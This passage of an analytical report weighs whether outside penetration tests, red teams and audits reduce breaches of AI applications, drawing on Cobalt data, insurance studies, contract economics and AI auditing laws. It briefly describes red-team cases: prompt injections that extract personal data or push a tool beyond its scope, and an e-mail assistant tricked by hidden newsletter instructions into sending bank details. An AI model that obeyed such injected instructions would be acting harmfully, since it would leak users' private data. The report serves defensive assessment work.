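In 2024, almost a fifth of Cobalt's AI findings were SQL injections. These flaws are in the customer's code, and programmers have known how to fix them for decades. Testers usually rate SQL injection as serious. If they did so in these tests, SQL injections made up about 60% of the serious findings. Customers fixed only 21% of serious findings, so even if every repair had gone to an SQL injection, about two thirds of the injections would have stayed open. This estimate is rough because the 21% covers 2022 to early 2025 and some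 of the injections may have been minor, but it suggests that customers left many ordinary flaws unrepaired too.

Cobalt's 2025 report on language models also describes three cases in which the remedies did not require a change to the model. In the first, testers used a prompt injection to make a financial company's fraud detection tool reveal personal data and the structure of its database. The repair included limiting the model to the data fields it needed. In the second, testers overloaded a fraud detection tool with computationally demanding queries, which the company could prevent by limiting how many it accepted. In the third, testers gradually led a tool for analysing financial data beyond its permitted scope, and Cobalt recommended narrower permissions.

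Other specialists blame a lack of knowledge or unclear responsibility. In CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026), Adrian Furtuna of Pentest-Tools.com says developers know how to fix an SQL injection but often have no routine for a prompt injection, so they hesitate even when the severity is clear. Benny Lakunishok of Zero Networks says repairs slow down when AI projects involve engineering, security, legal and purchasing teams. Cobalt gave similar reasons in 2025 and also cited pressure to launch quickly and managers who accept the risk.

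A buyer needs to know which explanation is right. If the supplier's model is the obstacle, testing the same application again will mostly find more flaws that the client can't repair. If the client's engineers don't know what to do, an outside specialist who stays to help with the redesign could be more useful than one who delivers a longer report. Cobalt could help settle the question by recording whether the repair for each open finding depends on the supplier.

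It would also help to know what Cobalt counts as a repair. Suppose a company responds to a prompt injection by removing its e-mail assistant's permission to send messages. The model will still follow instructions in a malicious newsletter, but it can no longer forward bank details. A strict tester might leave the finding open because the injection still works, while another might close it because the injection can no longer cause that harm.

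### The claim that continuous testing speeds up repairs

On its page for the report, Cobalt says that 45% of organisations with a "programmatic" approach, meaning continuous and planned testing, resolve critical findings within three days, compared with 10% of those that test mainly to satisfy a rule.

The claim differs between Cobalt publications. In Ollmann's article on the report's main points, leading teams meet their own three-day deadlines 45% of the time, compared with 6% for teams that test irregularly. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) refers to organisations that repair critical AI findings "4.5x faster than their peers". The original claim was about the chance of meeting a deadline for critical findings in general, so it doesn't show that these organisations work 4.5 times as fast, or that the ratio is the same for AI.

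The figures may also be self-reported. Cobalt's opinion survey sorted respondents by their approach to testing and was double-blind, so Cobalt could not easily have matched the answers with its test records. Self-reports are a poor measure of repair speed. In the same survey, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners said the same.

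Even if the figures were accurate, the comparison would not show that continuous testing causes faster repairs. A company that can afford to test all year may also have more engineers available to fix what the testers find. Cobalt says the faster organisations have better structure, not bigger budgets, but it does not compare companies with similar budgets. Repair times also varied with size in the 2025 data. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees took a median of 61 days to resolve serious findings, while those with up to 100 took 27. Following the same companies before and after they switched to continuous testing would give more convincing evidence.

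In the test records, the fastest tenth of organisations took 10 days to fix half of their high-risk findings, while the slowest tenth took 249 days. Any ranking has extremes, but Cyentia also found that leaders and laggards started with about the same share of high-risk issues, so the difference between them arose after the tester had delivered the report.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI application has ten high-risk flaws, and each independently gives attackers a 10% chance of breaking in during the next year. The chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. A tester finds five of the flaws. If the client fixes two, which is close to Cobalt's repair rate for AI, the risk falls to 57%. If it fixes all five, the risk falls to 41%. Fixing only two therefore gives the client about a third of the risk reduction it would get from fixing all five.

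Known flaws appear to cause real incidents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Over 80% of organizations that miss 24-hour patch window report security incidents* (2026), nearly half of the respondents who had suffered an incident in a running system said it involved a flaw their security team had identified before release.

### Incidents and insurance claims involving AI

No public study appears to compare AI incidents, losses or insurance claims at organisations with and without outside assessments. The third step in the chain has therefore not been measured for AI systems.

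Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) gives the causes of AI incidents as reported by the 19% of surveyed organisations that had one. These were about 85 respondents, who could choose several causes. The most common was "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without approval, at 44%. Improper output handling and data or model poisoning followed at 41% each, then supply chain problems at 35% and prompt injection at 34%.

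If these answers are right, a penetration test of the company's approved chatbot would have missed the most common cause, because the test would not have covered tools the company didn't know about. The high figure for poisoning is surprising, though, because poisoning is hard to detect. Some respondents may have used the word for any case in which bad data got into a system.

A proper comparison of companies with and without an assessment would need a large sample. Suppose 2% of unassessed companies have a serious AI incident each year, and an assessment halves the risk to 1%. Researchers would need about 2,300 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No testing firm is likely to have that many similar AI clients, let alone a matching group that it didn't test. Insurers are better placed, because they could ask applicants whether an outsider had tested their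 AI systems and then compare claims between the two groups.

### Exposed systems and slow patching

Conventional cybersecurity has better data, partly because insurers have begun to publish it. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities. They included a study only if it met three conditions:

- The data came from real systems exposed to real attackers.
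- The study examined the effect of security controls, procedures or technologies.
- The outcome mattered to the whole organisation, such as an insurance claim. A purely technical result, such as whether antivirus software recognised a certain program, did not count.

These conditions would exclude nearly all the AI evidence discussed so far. Competitions and penetration tests have no real attackers, and a count of flaws is not an outcome that matters to the whole organisation.

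Woods and Seymour extracted 128 variables from the studies. The studies' methods differed too much to combine their numbers, so Woods and Seymour looked for measures that repeatedly ranked near the top. The strongest predictor of incidents was the organisation's attack surface, meaning everything an attacker can reach, followed by how quickly the organisation applied security updates.

The insurance broker Marsh divided the probability of a claim among companies that said they lacked a control by the probability among companies that said they had it.

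| Control | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Hardening (safer settings, with unneeded functions removed) | 5.58 |
| Control of accounts with special privileges | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of computers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| E-mail filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) | 1.44 |

Marsh examined each control separately. Companies that harden their systems probably do many other things well, so the 5.58 figure partly reflects those practices. Other evidence supports Marsh's finding, though. The insurer Coalition found that policyholders with one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to file a claim, and that those using software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to file one. Patching speed ranked second among the predictors of claims in each of two rating companies' scans.

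The low ratio for multi-factor authentication is puzzling, because a study of Microsoft accounts found that this control reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies may apply it inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. They conclude that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. The same may be true of penetration tests, which range from two weeks of skilled work to an automated scan.

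Their review reports no results for penetration tests, red teams, outside audits or managed security services, in which another company watches or runs a client's defences. So it offers evidence about what testers should help a client achieve, but not about whether hiring them works. Woods and Seymour warn against reading much into missing results, because researchers tend to study what they can measure from outside, such as open network ports.

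They note that an IT team can take the most effective steps by following free public advice, which they find reassuring because most of the data came from companies with something to sell. This also gives a small organisation reason to bring its updates under control before buying a sophisticated test, though an outside tester could still identify forgotten servers that need updating.

### Cyber Essentials

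The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme comes closer to a test of outside assurance. To earn a certificate, an organisation must have five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on user access and protection against malware. At the basic level, an outside body checks the organisation's answers to a questionnaire. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds a technical test.

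An often-repeated figure for the effectiveness of the Cyber Essentials controls, 98.5%, comes from a simulation that Such and colleagues published in 2019. As Woods and Seymour describe it, the researchers invented four companies with their own networks and drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from a list of ten thousand. Of the 200 drawn, 137 could have affected at least one of the companies, and the controls completely or partly mitigated 135 of them, or 98.5%.

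The 98.5% figure is the share of vulnerabilities that the controls at least partly mitigated in the simulation, not the share of attacks they would stop. The simulation assumed that companies install updates promptly, which many don't. It also treated every vulnerability as equally important, but real attackers exploit only about 5% of known vulnerabilities, and they choose the ones that get them in with the least effort. In this sample, 5% would be about seven vulnerabilities. If the two unmitigated ones were among those seven, the controls would protect against only 71% of the flaws that attackers actually use.

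Later figures come from real insurance claims. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, an October 2024 speech, a UK government minister said that organisations with Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to make a claim than those without it. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) gives an earlier figure of 80% fewer claims, which it traces to a 2023 review by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

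 The difference is large enough that the controls probably do help, but at least three other things could have widened it.

The first is who gets certified. Just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Companies that volunteer for a security scheme were probably more careful to begin with. Size may also matter, because one study that Woods and Seymour reviewed found that revenue was the best predictor of a claim. If the certified companies were mostly small and the others included large ones, certified companies would have made fewer claims even if the certificate did nothing. The speech doesn't mention adjusting for size.

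Another complication is that many providers include insurance with the certificate, often free, according to CyberSmart, which sells certification. A company insured this way may have less to lose than one that sought cover, or may forget that it can claim.

It is also unclear whether the figure reflects the effect of the certificate or of the controls. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* gives the same 92% for companies "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place". If the controls account for the difference, a company could get most of the benefit by adopting them without an assessor. An assessor may still be needed to get the company to adopt them fully, but comparing certified and uncertified companies can't show whether that is so.

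The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned an evaluation of the scheme from Pye Tait Consulting in 2023. In its survey, 80% of respondents agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. The respondents had already chosen the scheme, so their opinion adds little to the claims data.

### Security spending, outsourcing and reverse causation

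Some studies seem to show that security measures make things worse. *The Data Security Paradox*, Rice Business' summary of research by two business school professors, is subtitled "Outsourcing security can make company data more vulnerable, rather than less." Anyone considering an outside tester might take this as a warning.

In *Estimating the Contextual Risk of Data Breach*, Sen and Borle (2015) found that higher investment in IT security went with a higher risk of data breaches, both within states and within industries. They suggested that this was because organisations spend the money on the wrong controls. They didn't measure outsourcing, so the research doesn't support the subtitle. The university's summary mentions outsourcing as a possible reason why disclosure laws might not benefit consumers.

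Reverse causation is a simpler possible explanation for the finding about investment. An organisation that suffers a breach usually spends more on security afterwards, so breaches and spending rise together even if the spending works.

Sen and Borle used earlier security investment to predict later breaches, and current investment gave results in the same direction. Using earlier investment helps somewhat, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of spending from the effect of risk when risk persists. Banks are attacked and spend heavily on security every year, so last year's spending will still predict this year's attacks.

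*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, shows how much reverse causation can distort the results. It uses a mandatory official survey that asked Israeli companies which of 20 precautions they took and whether they had handled a cyberattack in the past year. In a simple comparison of 993 companies, each extra precaution was associated with a probability of an incident 2.3 percentage points higher, even after the researchers controlled for size, industry and use of cloud services.

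They then used an instrumental variable, something that affects how many precautions a company takes but is not a result of the attacks. They chose whether the company had fully implemented government security guidance issued in 2017, before the period the survey covered. The method works in two steps:

1. Companies that had implemented the guidance took 1.24 more precautions than similar companies that had not.
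2. They were also about 5.8 percentage points less likely to have had an incident.

The effect had reversed sign. If the extra precautions account for the whole difference, each one reduced the probability of an incident by about 4.7 percentage points (5.8 ÷ 1.24).

Gandal and colleagues estimated that six basic precautions, including prompt updates and multi-factor authentication, reduced the probability of an incident from 80% to 42% for large companies that sold online and used cloud services. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a reduction of about 81 percentage points to an increase of about 5. The method also assumes that implementing government guidance affected incidents only through the precautions listed in the survey. Companies that follow the guidance may also have more alert staff, in which case the estimate would attribute the effect of that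 alertness to the precautions.

Gandal and colleagues cite a study of American hospitals in which timing made a similar difference. Hospitals that invested before a breach were less likely to suffer another. A different hospital study, however, found that investment and breaches were positively associated. Gandal and colleagues also cite mixed results on whether certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the main standard for managing information security, improved the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators.

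*Does the Outsider Help* examined outside testers and breaches directly. It reports that companies had more data breaches after adopting bug bounties, except for highly risk-averse companies, which had fewer. It attributes the increase to bounties attracting malicious hackers as well as helpful ones. Reverse causation is possible here too, because a company may start a bounty after a breach or because it expects one. Outside reports may also reveal breaches that would have gone unnoticed. The finding is weak evidence about hiring a penetration testing firm, whose staff work under contract and are known to the client by name.

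### How far the results apply to AI systems

The evidence on patching and exposed systems applies directly to the conventional parts of an AI application. An assistant runs on servers, uses software libraries and often searches a database, and attackers can exploit all of these in familiar ways. Examples include the SQL injections in Cobalt's records and the outdated video library that Microsoft's red team found.

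It applies less well to prompt injection, which can't be patched in the usual sense. The nearest equivalent to reducing the attack surface is removing permissions and data sources that the assistant doesn't need. This should help, but no insurer has published a ratio for it like Marsh's 5.58 for hardening.

Findings about the choice of supplier may carry over better to generative AI. Coalition found that companies with exposed devices from one maker of remote-access equipment were three times as likely to file a claim. In the competition, models also differed widely in how often they followed hidden instructions, so a deployer may be able to reduce its risk by changing models. Insurers would need to record which model each client uses before anyone could confirm this from claims.

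Of the existing forms of assurance, certificates apply least well to AI assistants. The NCSC designed Cyber Essentials around attacks from the internet that use publicly known tools. A newsletter with hidden instructions contains no malware and passes through the firewall as ordinary mail, and the assistant that reads it may be fully updated. A company could therefore meet the certificate's requirements and still have its assistant send a customer's bank details to a stranger.

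## Incentives, independence and the decision to hire

Nobody has measured whether outside assessments reduce breaches of AI systems, so a buyer has to rely partly on reasoning about incentives. Economists have studied what to expect when a company pays another firm for security, but most of their work concerns managed security services, which run all year. Only some of it applies to a two-week test of an AI assistant.

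### Paying one firm to prevent breaches and to find them

A company that buys security often can't tell whether it has suffered a breach, and neither can its provider without a specialised effort to look. *Outsourcing Information Security* (Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2014) examines how this affects contracts.

Companies usually hire the same provider to prevent breaches and to detect them. If the contract makes the provider pay for every breach that comes to light, the provider has a reason to prevent breaches, but it also loses money whenever it detects one. Cezar and colleagues show that hiring one provider for both jobs gives it a significant disincentive to put effort into detection.

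In a hypothetical case, a client has a 20% chance of a breach each year, and its provider must pay $100,000 if one is discovered. Ordinary monitoring would catch half of all breaches, and better monitoring, for another $5,000, would catch 90%. The better monitoring makes the provider 8 percentage points more likely to have to pay (20% × 40%), which costs it $8,000 on average. Adding the $5,000 for the monitoring itself, the provider would lose $13,000. If catching a breach early saves the client $300,000, the better monitoring is worth $24,000 to the client, but the provider has no reason to supply it.

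The client could offer the provider a bonus for each breach it reports. In this example, better monitoring would be profitable for the provider only if the bonus were at least $162,500. The provider would then gain at least $62,500 from each reported breach after penalties, so it would have little reason to prevent breaches.

Some security experts recommend hiring one firm for prevention and another for detection, so that the client can penalise the first for each breach and reward the second for finding it. Cezar and colleagues conclude that this helps with detection but creates new conflicts between the client and its providers. For example, a firm that earns a bonus for each breach it finds has no financial reason to help prevent the next one. The client also loses the benefit of having one team do both jobs, since the people who run the defences know where an intruder is likely to appear.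 Splitting the work can therefore be worse than hiring a single provider. Cezar and colleagues propose a third contract that does better than both in several respects.

A firm hired to attack an e-mail assistant for a fortnight usually has no part in running its defences, so it can report flaws without exposing its own mistakes. But it has a conflict of interest if it also designed the assistant's filters. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives this as a case in which a favourable report deserves scrutiny. She runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in stricter rules for assessors, but the point is sound. A client can avoid the conflict by buying the design workshop from one firm and the test from another, although it will have to pay for the second firm's time to learn the system.

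Even in a short test, the client can't easily observe how much effort the tester makes. A report with no serious findings could come from a careful tester and a well-built system, or from a tester who stopped early. The client can reduce this uncertainty by asking for a log of every attempt, including failed ones.

### Making both sides liable

In 2013, the American retailer Target lost more than 100 million customer records in a breach that cost it $148 million. Its security vendor, FireEye, had apparently detected the attack and warned Target, which did nothing. Hui, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing*, use this case to show that the client's effort matters as well as the provider's.

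In their model, the client's system is worth v if no breach happens and nothing if one does. The probability of a breach, B, falls when either side works harder, though each extra bit of effort helps less than the last. If there is a breach, the provider compensates the client for a share β of the value. The two sides' payoffs are:

Client: (1 − B(1 − β)) × v − cost of the client's effort − price

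Provider: price − Bβv − cost of the provider's effort

If the provider bears a share β of the cost of a breach, it bears the full cost only when β is 1, and the client only when β is 0, so no fixed share gives both sides enough reason to work. In an invented example, a breach costs the client $1 million. The yearly risk of a breach is 30% if both sides are careless, 15% if only one is careful and 5% if both are. Being careful costs each side $60,000.

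| Compensation after a breach | Who is careful | Yearly risk | Expected loss plus cost of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Provider only | 15% | $210,000 |
| None | Client only | 15% | $210,000 |
| Half | One of the two | 15% | $210,000 |
| Full if the client was careful, otherwise none | Both | 5% | $170,000 |

With half compensation, once one side is careful, the other would have to spend $60,000 to save itself $50,000. The contract in the last row, which Hui and colleagues call threshold-based liability, solves this because a careless client would bear the whole loss. They also describe a variable contract, in which compensation shrinks as the client's neglect increases. If neglect raised the risk from 5% to 15%, the client would receive a third of its loss.

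Under both contracts, someone must determine after a breach how careful the client was. Attackers may have deleted the logs, and an auditor with a checklist may miss work that isn't on it. Small errors in this assessment are less of a problem under the threshold contract, because the two sides can set the required level of care slightly lower to allow for them.

Real contracts offer much less compensation. Most of the contracts that Hui and colleagues surveyed refunded part of the provider's fee. Dell SecureWorks, for example, offered a thirtieth of the monthly charge for several of its services and only a limited warranty for external penetration testing. A provider that can lose at most a day's fee bears almost none of the client's loss.

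The model's assumption that both sides have to work fits a one-off AI assessment well, since attackers can still exploit a flaw that the tester finds but the client ignores. The client's effort is also fairly easy to check, because a retest shows whether the repairs hold.

Other assumptions in the model fit red-teaming badly. In the model, both sides know how much their efforts reduce the risk, but nobody knows this for prompt injection. The provider also protects the system throughout the contract, whereas a tester leaves after two weeks. The supplier may replace the language model a month later, or the client may connect the assistant to its payroll system. If the assistant then leaks data, it would be hard to establish whether a competent tester should have found the weakness, so making testers liable for later breaches is probably unrealistic.

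A smaller version could still work. The tester could agree to a free retest if the client repairs all the serious flaws within 60 days, and the client could hold back part of the fee until then. Each side would lose something by neglecting its part, and neither would have to prove what caused a breach.

A written report can put pressure on the client. Federal auditors warned the health insurer Premera Blue Cross about inadequate security three weeks before its 2014 breach, and Hui and colleagues note that such evidence could determine whether the company was negligent. The prospect of being sued may encourage a client to fix what testers find, but also to keep awkward parts of its system out of the test.

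Hiring outsiders also creates a risk of leaks. Feng, Li and Zhang argue that economic studies favouring full outsourcing of security had ignored this risk, and that a company should assess it first. An AI tester may leave with the assistant's standing instructions, samples of private mail and a list of flaws the client hasn't yet fixed.

### Who chooses, pays and reads the report

Training can't make an in-house team independent of its employer, and hiring an outsider doesn't guarantee independence either. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected.

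Letting companies choose their assessors can distort the results even if everyone is honest. Suppose one testing firm typically finds twelve serious flaws in an assistant and another finds three. A company that wants to repair its product should prefer the first, but one that needs a reassuring document for customers may prefer the second. If enough companies choose lenient testers, strict ones will lose business. Having the client pay for the assessment is therefore much less of a problem when the client wants to learn about flaws.

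The client usually also sets the scope. Desai warns that customers may mistake a narrow set of favourable findings for an endorsement of the whole system. She recommends that assessors disclose commercial relationships before starting, use defined criteria, and submit their own work to independent review. She also thinks they need enough evidence and the freedom to report findings the client won't like.

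Whoever controls the report can keep it private. A deployer that only wants to fix its assistant has good reason to withhold the details, since they would help attackers. But a customer who receives a one-page summary from the seller can't tell what the seller left out. The customer could ask the assessor to send the summary directly, including the scope, the dates and the number of serious flaws still open.

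*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) examines these problems for frontier developers, which train the most capable models. It notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. It recommends mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between AI companies and audit roles. It also recommends exploring ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

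One proposal is a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. Either could make an auditor's next contract depend less on pleasing the client, but only if its own funding did not come from those clients.

Assessors have a reputation to lose. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. The risk to reputation deters careless work when a failure becomes public and people can trace it to the assessor. Case reports on AI rarely include enough detail for that, so AI testers probably have less to fear from doing careless work than accountants do.

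### When an AI company buys a testing firm

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, which makes a tool for attacking and evaluating AI applications. The purchase was still subject to closing conditions, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed. OpenAI said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents, and continue the open-source project. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool and 130,000 were active each month.

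The purchase could improve security. A company that builds an agent on Frontier would get attack tests without having to find and install them, and many companies that would never have hired a tester might run them. Promptfoo's engineers will presumably be as skilled as before.

A deployer that uses Promptfoo to test an assistant running on an OpenAI model would be checking the supplier's product with the supplier's own tool. This is fine for finding flaws to repair, but the results are weaker evidence for a customer choosing between OpenAI's model and a rival's, because OpenAI would gain from a comparison that favoured its own. There is no sign that OpenAI has interfered with the tests. Outsiders can inspect Promptfoo's open-source code, but they can't see which attacks its engineers decided not to add.

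A security company that buys a testing firm creates a different conflict of interest. If the company sells a filter for hostile prompts, it earns more when testers find flaws the filter would fix than when they advise removing one of the AI system's permissions. A client can ask the tester to list, for each serious flaw, at least one remedy that doesn't involve buying anything from the tester or its owner.

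### Four levels of assurance

Audits also differ in how much they can establish, though readers may not realize this from the word "audit" alone. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers.

| Level | Usual length | What auditors can examine | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with some safeguards switched off, plus a little internal information | Achievable, with early pilots completed |
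| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Design details, logs, internal safety documents, incident records and staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026, with further investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of all models, and any other area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All systems, computing hardware and decision-making, with methods to catch active deception | Not yet feasible |

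"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At both levels, auditors can find honest mistakes but are less likely to detect deliberate deception. A developer could therefore pass an AAL-1 audit while hiding something important, even if the auditor did everything the level required.

The levels also reflect Brundage and colleagues' concern that an audit can reach the right conclusion about one product and still give readers the wrong impression of the company. An auditor might approve the main chatbot without examining an internal tool that has broader permissions. The tool that Binance's attackers used was internal, so an audit of Binance's public products could have missed it. An audit may also become outdated when somebody adds a data source, changes a filter or gives the system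 access to a new tool. The researchers want each report to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and to lapse when those conditions change.

The scheme is a proposal, and nobody has shown that developers audited at a higher level suffer fewer incidents. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, some of which could gain business from it. The scheme is too demanding for most deployers, but they can borrow the idea of attaching conditions to findings. For example, assessors of an e-mail assistant might limit their findings to a particular model version and set of permissions, and advise the company to test again if either changes.

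### New York City's audits of hiring tools

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, wants outside assessment done well but doubts that this will happen automatically. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), says that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise, but that evaluators still struggle to build tests that measure what they are meant to, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

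In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote both pieces, extends the charge of security theatre from red teaming to auditing.

The Center's example is New York City's Local Law 144, a 2021 law that took effect in 2023. Employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and must publish the results. The Center says the law appears to cover too little to change employers' behaviour much.

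The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 17 practitioners and experts about the law and concluded that it "resoundingly failed" to create a robust auditing system that made hiring fairer. The researchers could find only around 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit. Some of the others may not have broken the law, because it can be hard to tell whether it covers a particular tool. Some audits were also hard to find. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes student investigators searching through website footers, menus and FAQs. If trained searchers had this much trouble, few job applicants will have read the audits.

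Enforcement may now become stricter. In January, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) told employers to expect more investigations, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, after a critical audit of the city's enforcement of the law.

The law concerns bias, so it provides little evidence about how well outsiders find security flaws. It does show that a legal duty to hire an auditor can produce very few usable audits. The people the audits were supposed to protect did not choose the auditors or decide what they examined, and many probably never saw the results.

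### What laws and voluntary codes require

Most new rules on outside assessment of generative AI concern frontier developers. The American measures below include three sets of state laws that legislators enacted in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition, which advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California measures.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | A mandatory independent audit every year, with rules on access, record-keeping and publication |
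| California SB 813 | Future AI verification organisations | Working groups to set standards and procedures |
| California AB 1405 | People and firms that audit AI | A state register, and a ban on offering or conducting AI audits without being on it |
| Virginia HB 797 | No company yet | A study of how the state could license AI auditors |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | A voluntary promise to hire an external auditor |
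| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring or promotion tools | A mandatory independent bias audit every year |

These laws may take effect some time after they pass, so an affected company needs to check when its duties begin.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they later agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. But the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, and it doesn't define who is qualified or what independence means. Desai points out that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

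The US government has a separate framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. In August, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials had completed it but would not say whether they planned to publish it.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice for those developers also provides for independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. Britain's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is a policy paper from a previous government and doesn't require anyone to buy an assessment.

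None of these measures requires an ordinary company to have outsiders attack its e-mail assistant. The company may still need an assessment if an industry rule, insurance policy or customer contract requires one. It should find out exactly what kind of assessment would meet the requirement.

### A worked decision

A company with no such obligation has to decide whether an assessment is worth its price. In this example, the two repair rates come from Cobalt's field records, and all the other figures are invented. Cobalt calculated the two rates in different ways, so they serve only as low and high cases.

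The e-mail assistant has six serious flaws that the company's own team has missed. An outside firm would charge $40,000 and find four of them. Each flaw has a 5% chance of causing a $500,000 loss in the coming year, so leaving one open costs $25,000 on average.

| Share of findings repaired | Serious flaws removed | Loss avoided | Loss avoided minus the $40,000 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 4 × 0.38 = 1.52 | $38,000 | −$2,000 |
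| 86% | 4 × 0.86 = 3.44 | $86,000 | $46,000 |

The testers do the same work in both rows. The company breaks even if it repairs 40% of what they find, slightly more than the share of serious flaws in AI applications that Cobalt's customers repaired.

Now suppose the company has bought the assessment, is on course to repair 38% of the findings, and has another $20,000 to spend. It is considering four options:

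- More testing. A second firm would find the two remaining flaws. At the same repair rate, the company would remove 0.76 of a flaw.
- Repair. The money would pay for engineers' time and a specialist to help with the redesign, raising the repair rate from 38% to 86%. This would remove another 1.92 flaws.
- Training. The company's own team would find one more serious flaw a year for three years. At a 38% repair rate, this would remove 0.38 of a flaw each year.
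- Narrower permissions. The assistant could write drafts but no longer send them. Half of the 4.48 flaws still open would become harmless, including some that nobody had found.

| Use of the next $20,000 | Flaws removed or made harmless | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | 0.76 | $19,000 |
| Repair | 1.92 | $48,000 |
| Training | 1.14 over three years | $28,500 over three years |
| Narrower permissions | 2.24 | $56,000, before the cost of inconvenience |

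More testing is the only option that doesn't cover its cost. Narrower permissions would have the largest benefit if employees didn't then have to send each draft themselves. If 100 employees each lose a minute a day for 220 working days, and their time costs $60 an hour, the lost time costs $22,000 a year. That reduces the benefit to $34,000, which is less than the benefit of repair. A company whose employees already read every draft before it goes out would lose almost nothing, so it should probably change the permissions first.

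The company can't simply add these benefits together. Once it has removed the permission to send, some of the repairs matter less. Repair also makes later testing more valuable. With an 86% repair rate, the company would fix an average of 1.72 of the two flaws the second firm found. Those fixes would be worth $43,000, enough to make the second firm's test a good purchase when it was a poor one before.

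The 5% chance of a loss is the least certain figure, because nobody has good data on how often attackers exploit such flaws in AI assistants. If the true chance were 2%, even the original assessment, with its 86% repair rate, would avoid only $34,400 of losses, less than its fee. If a successful attack could cost $5 million, the assessment would be worth buying at either repair rate, even with a 2% chance of loss. The company can estimate the size of the loss better than its likelihood, by listing what the assistant can read and whom it can contact.

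The calculation leaves out the value of independence. Suppose a hospital will buy the company's assistant only after an outside test, and the sale would bring in $60,000 in profit. The assessment would pay for itself even if the company repaired nothing, as long as the hospital asked only whether a test had taken place. If the hospital also asked how many serious flaws remained open, the company would have to pay for repairs too.
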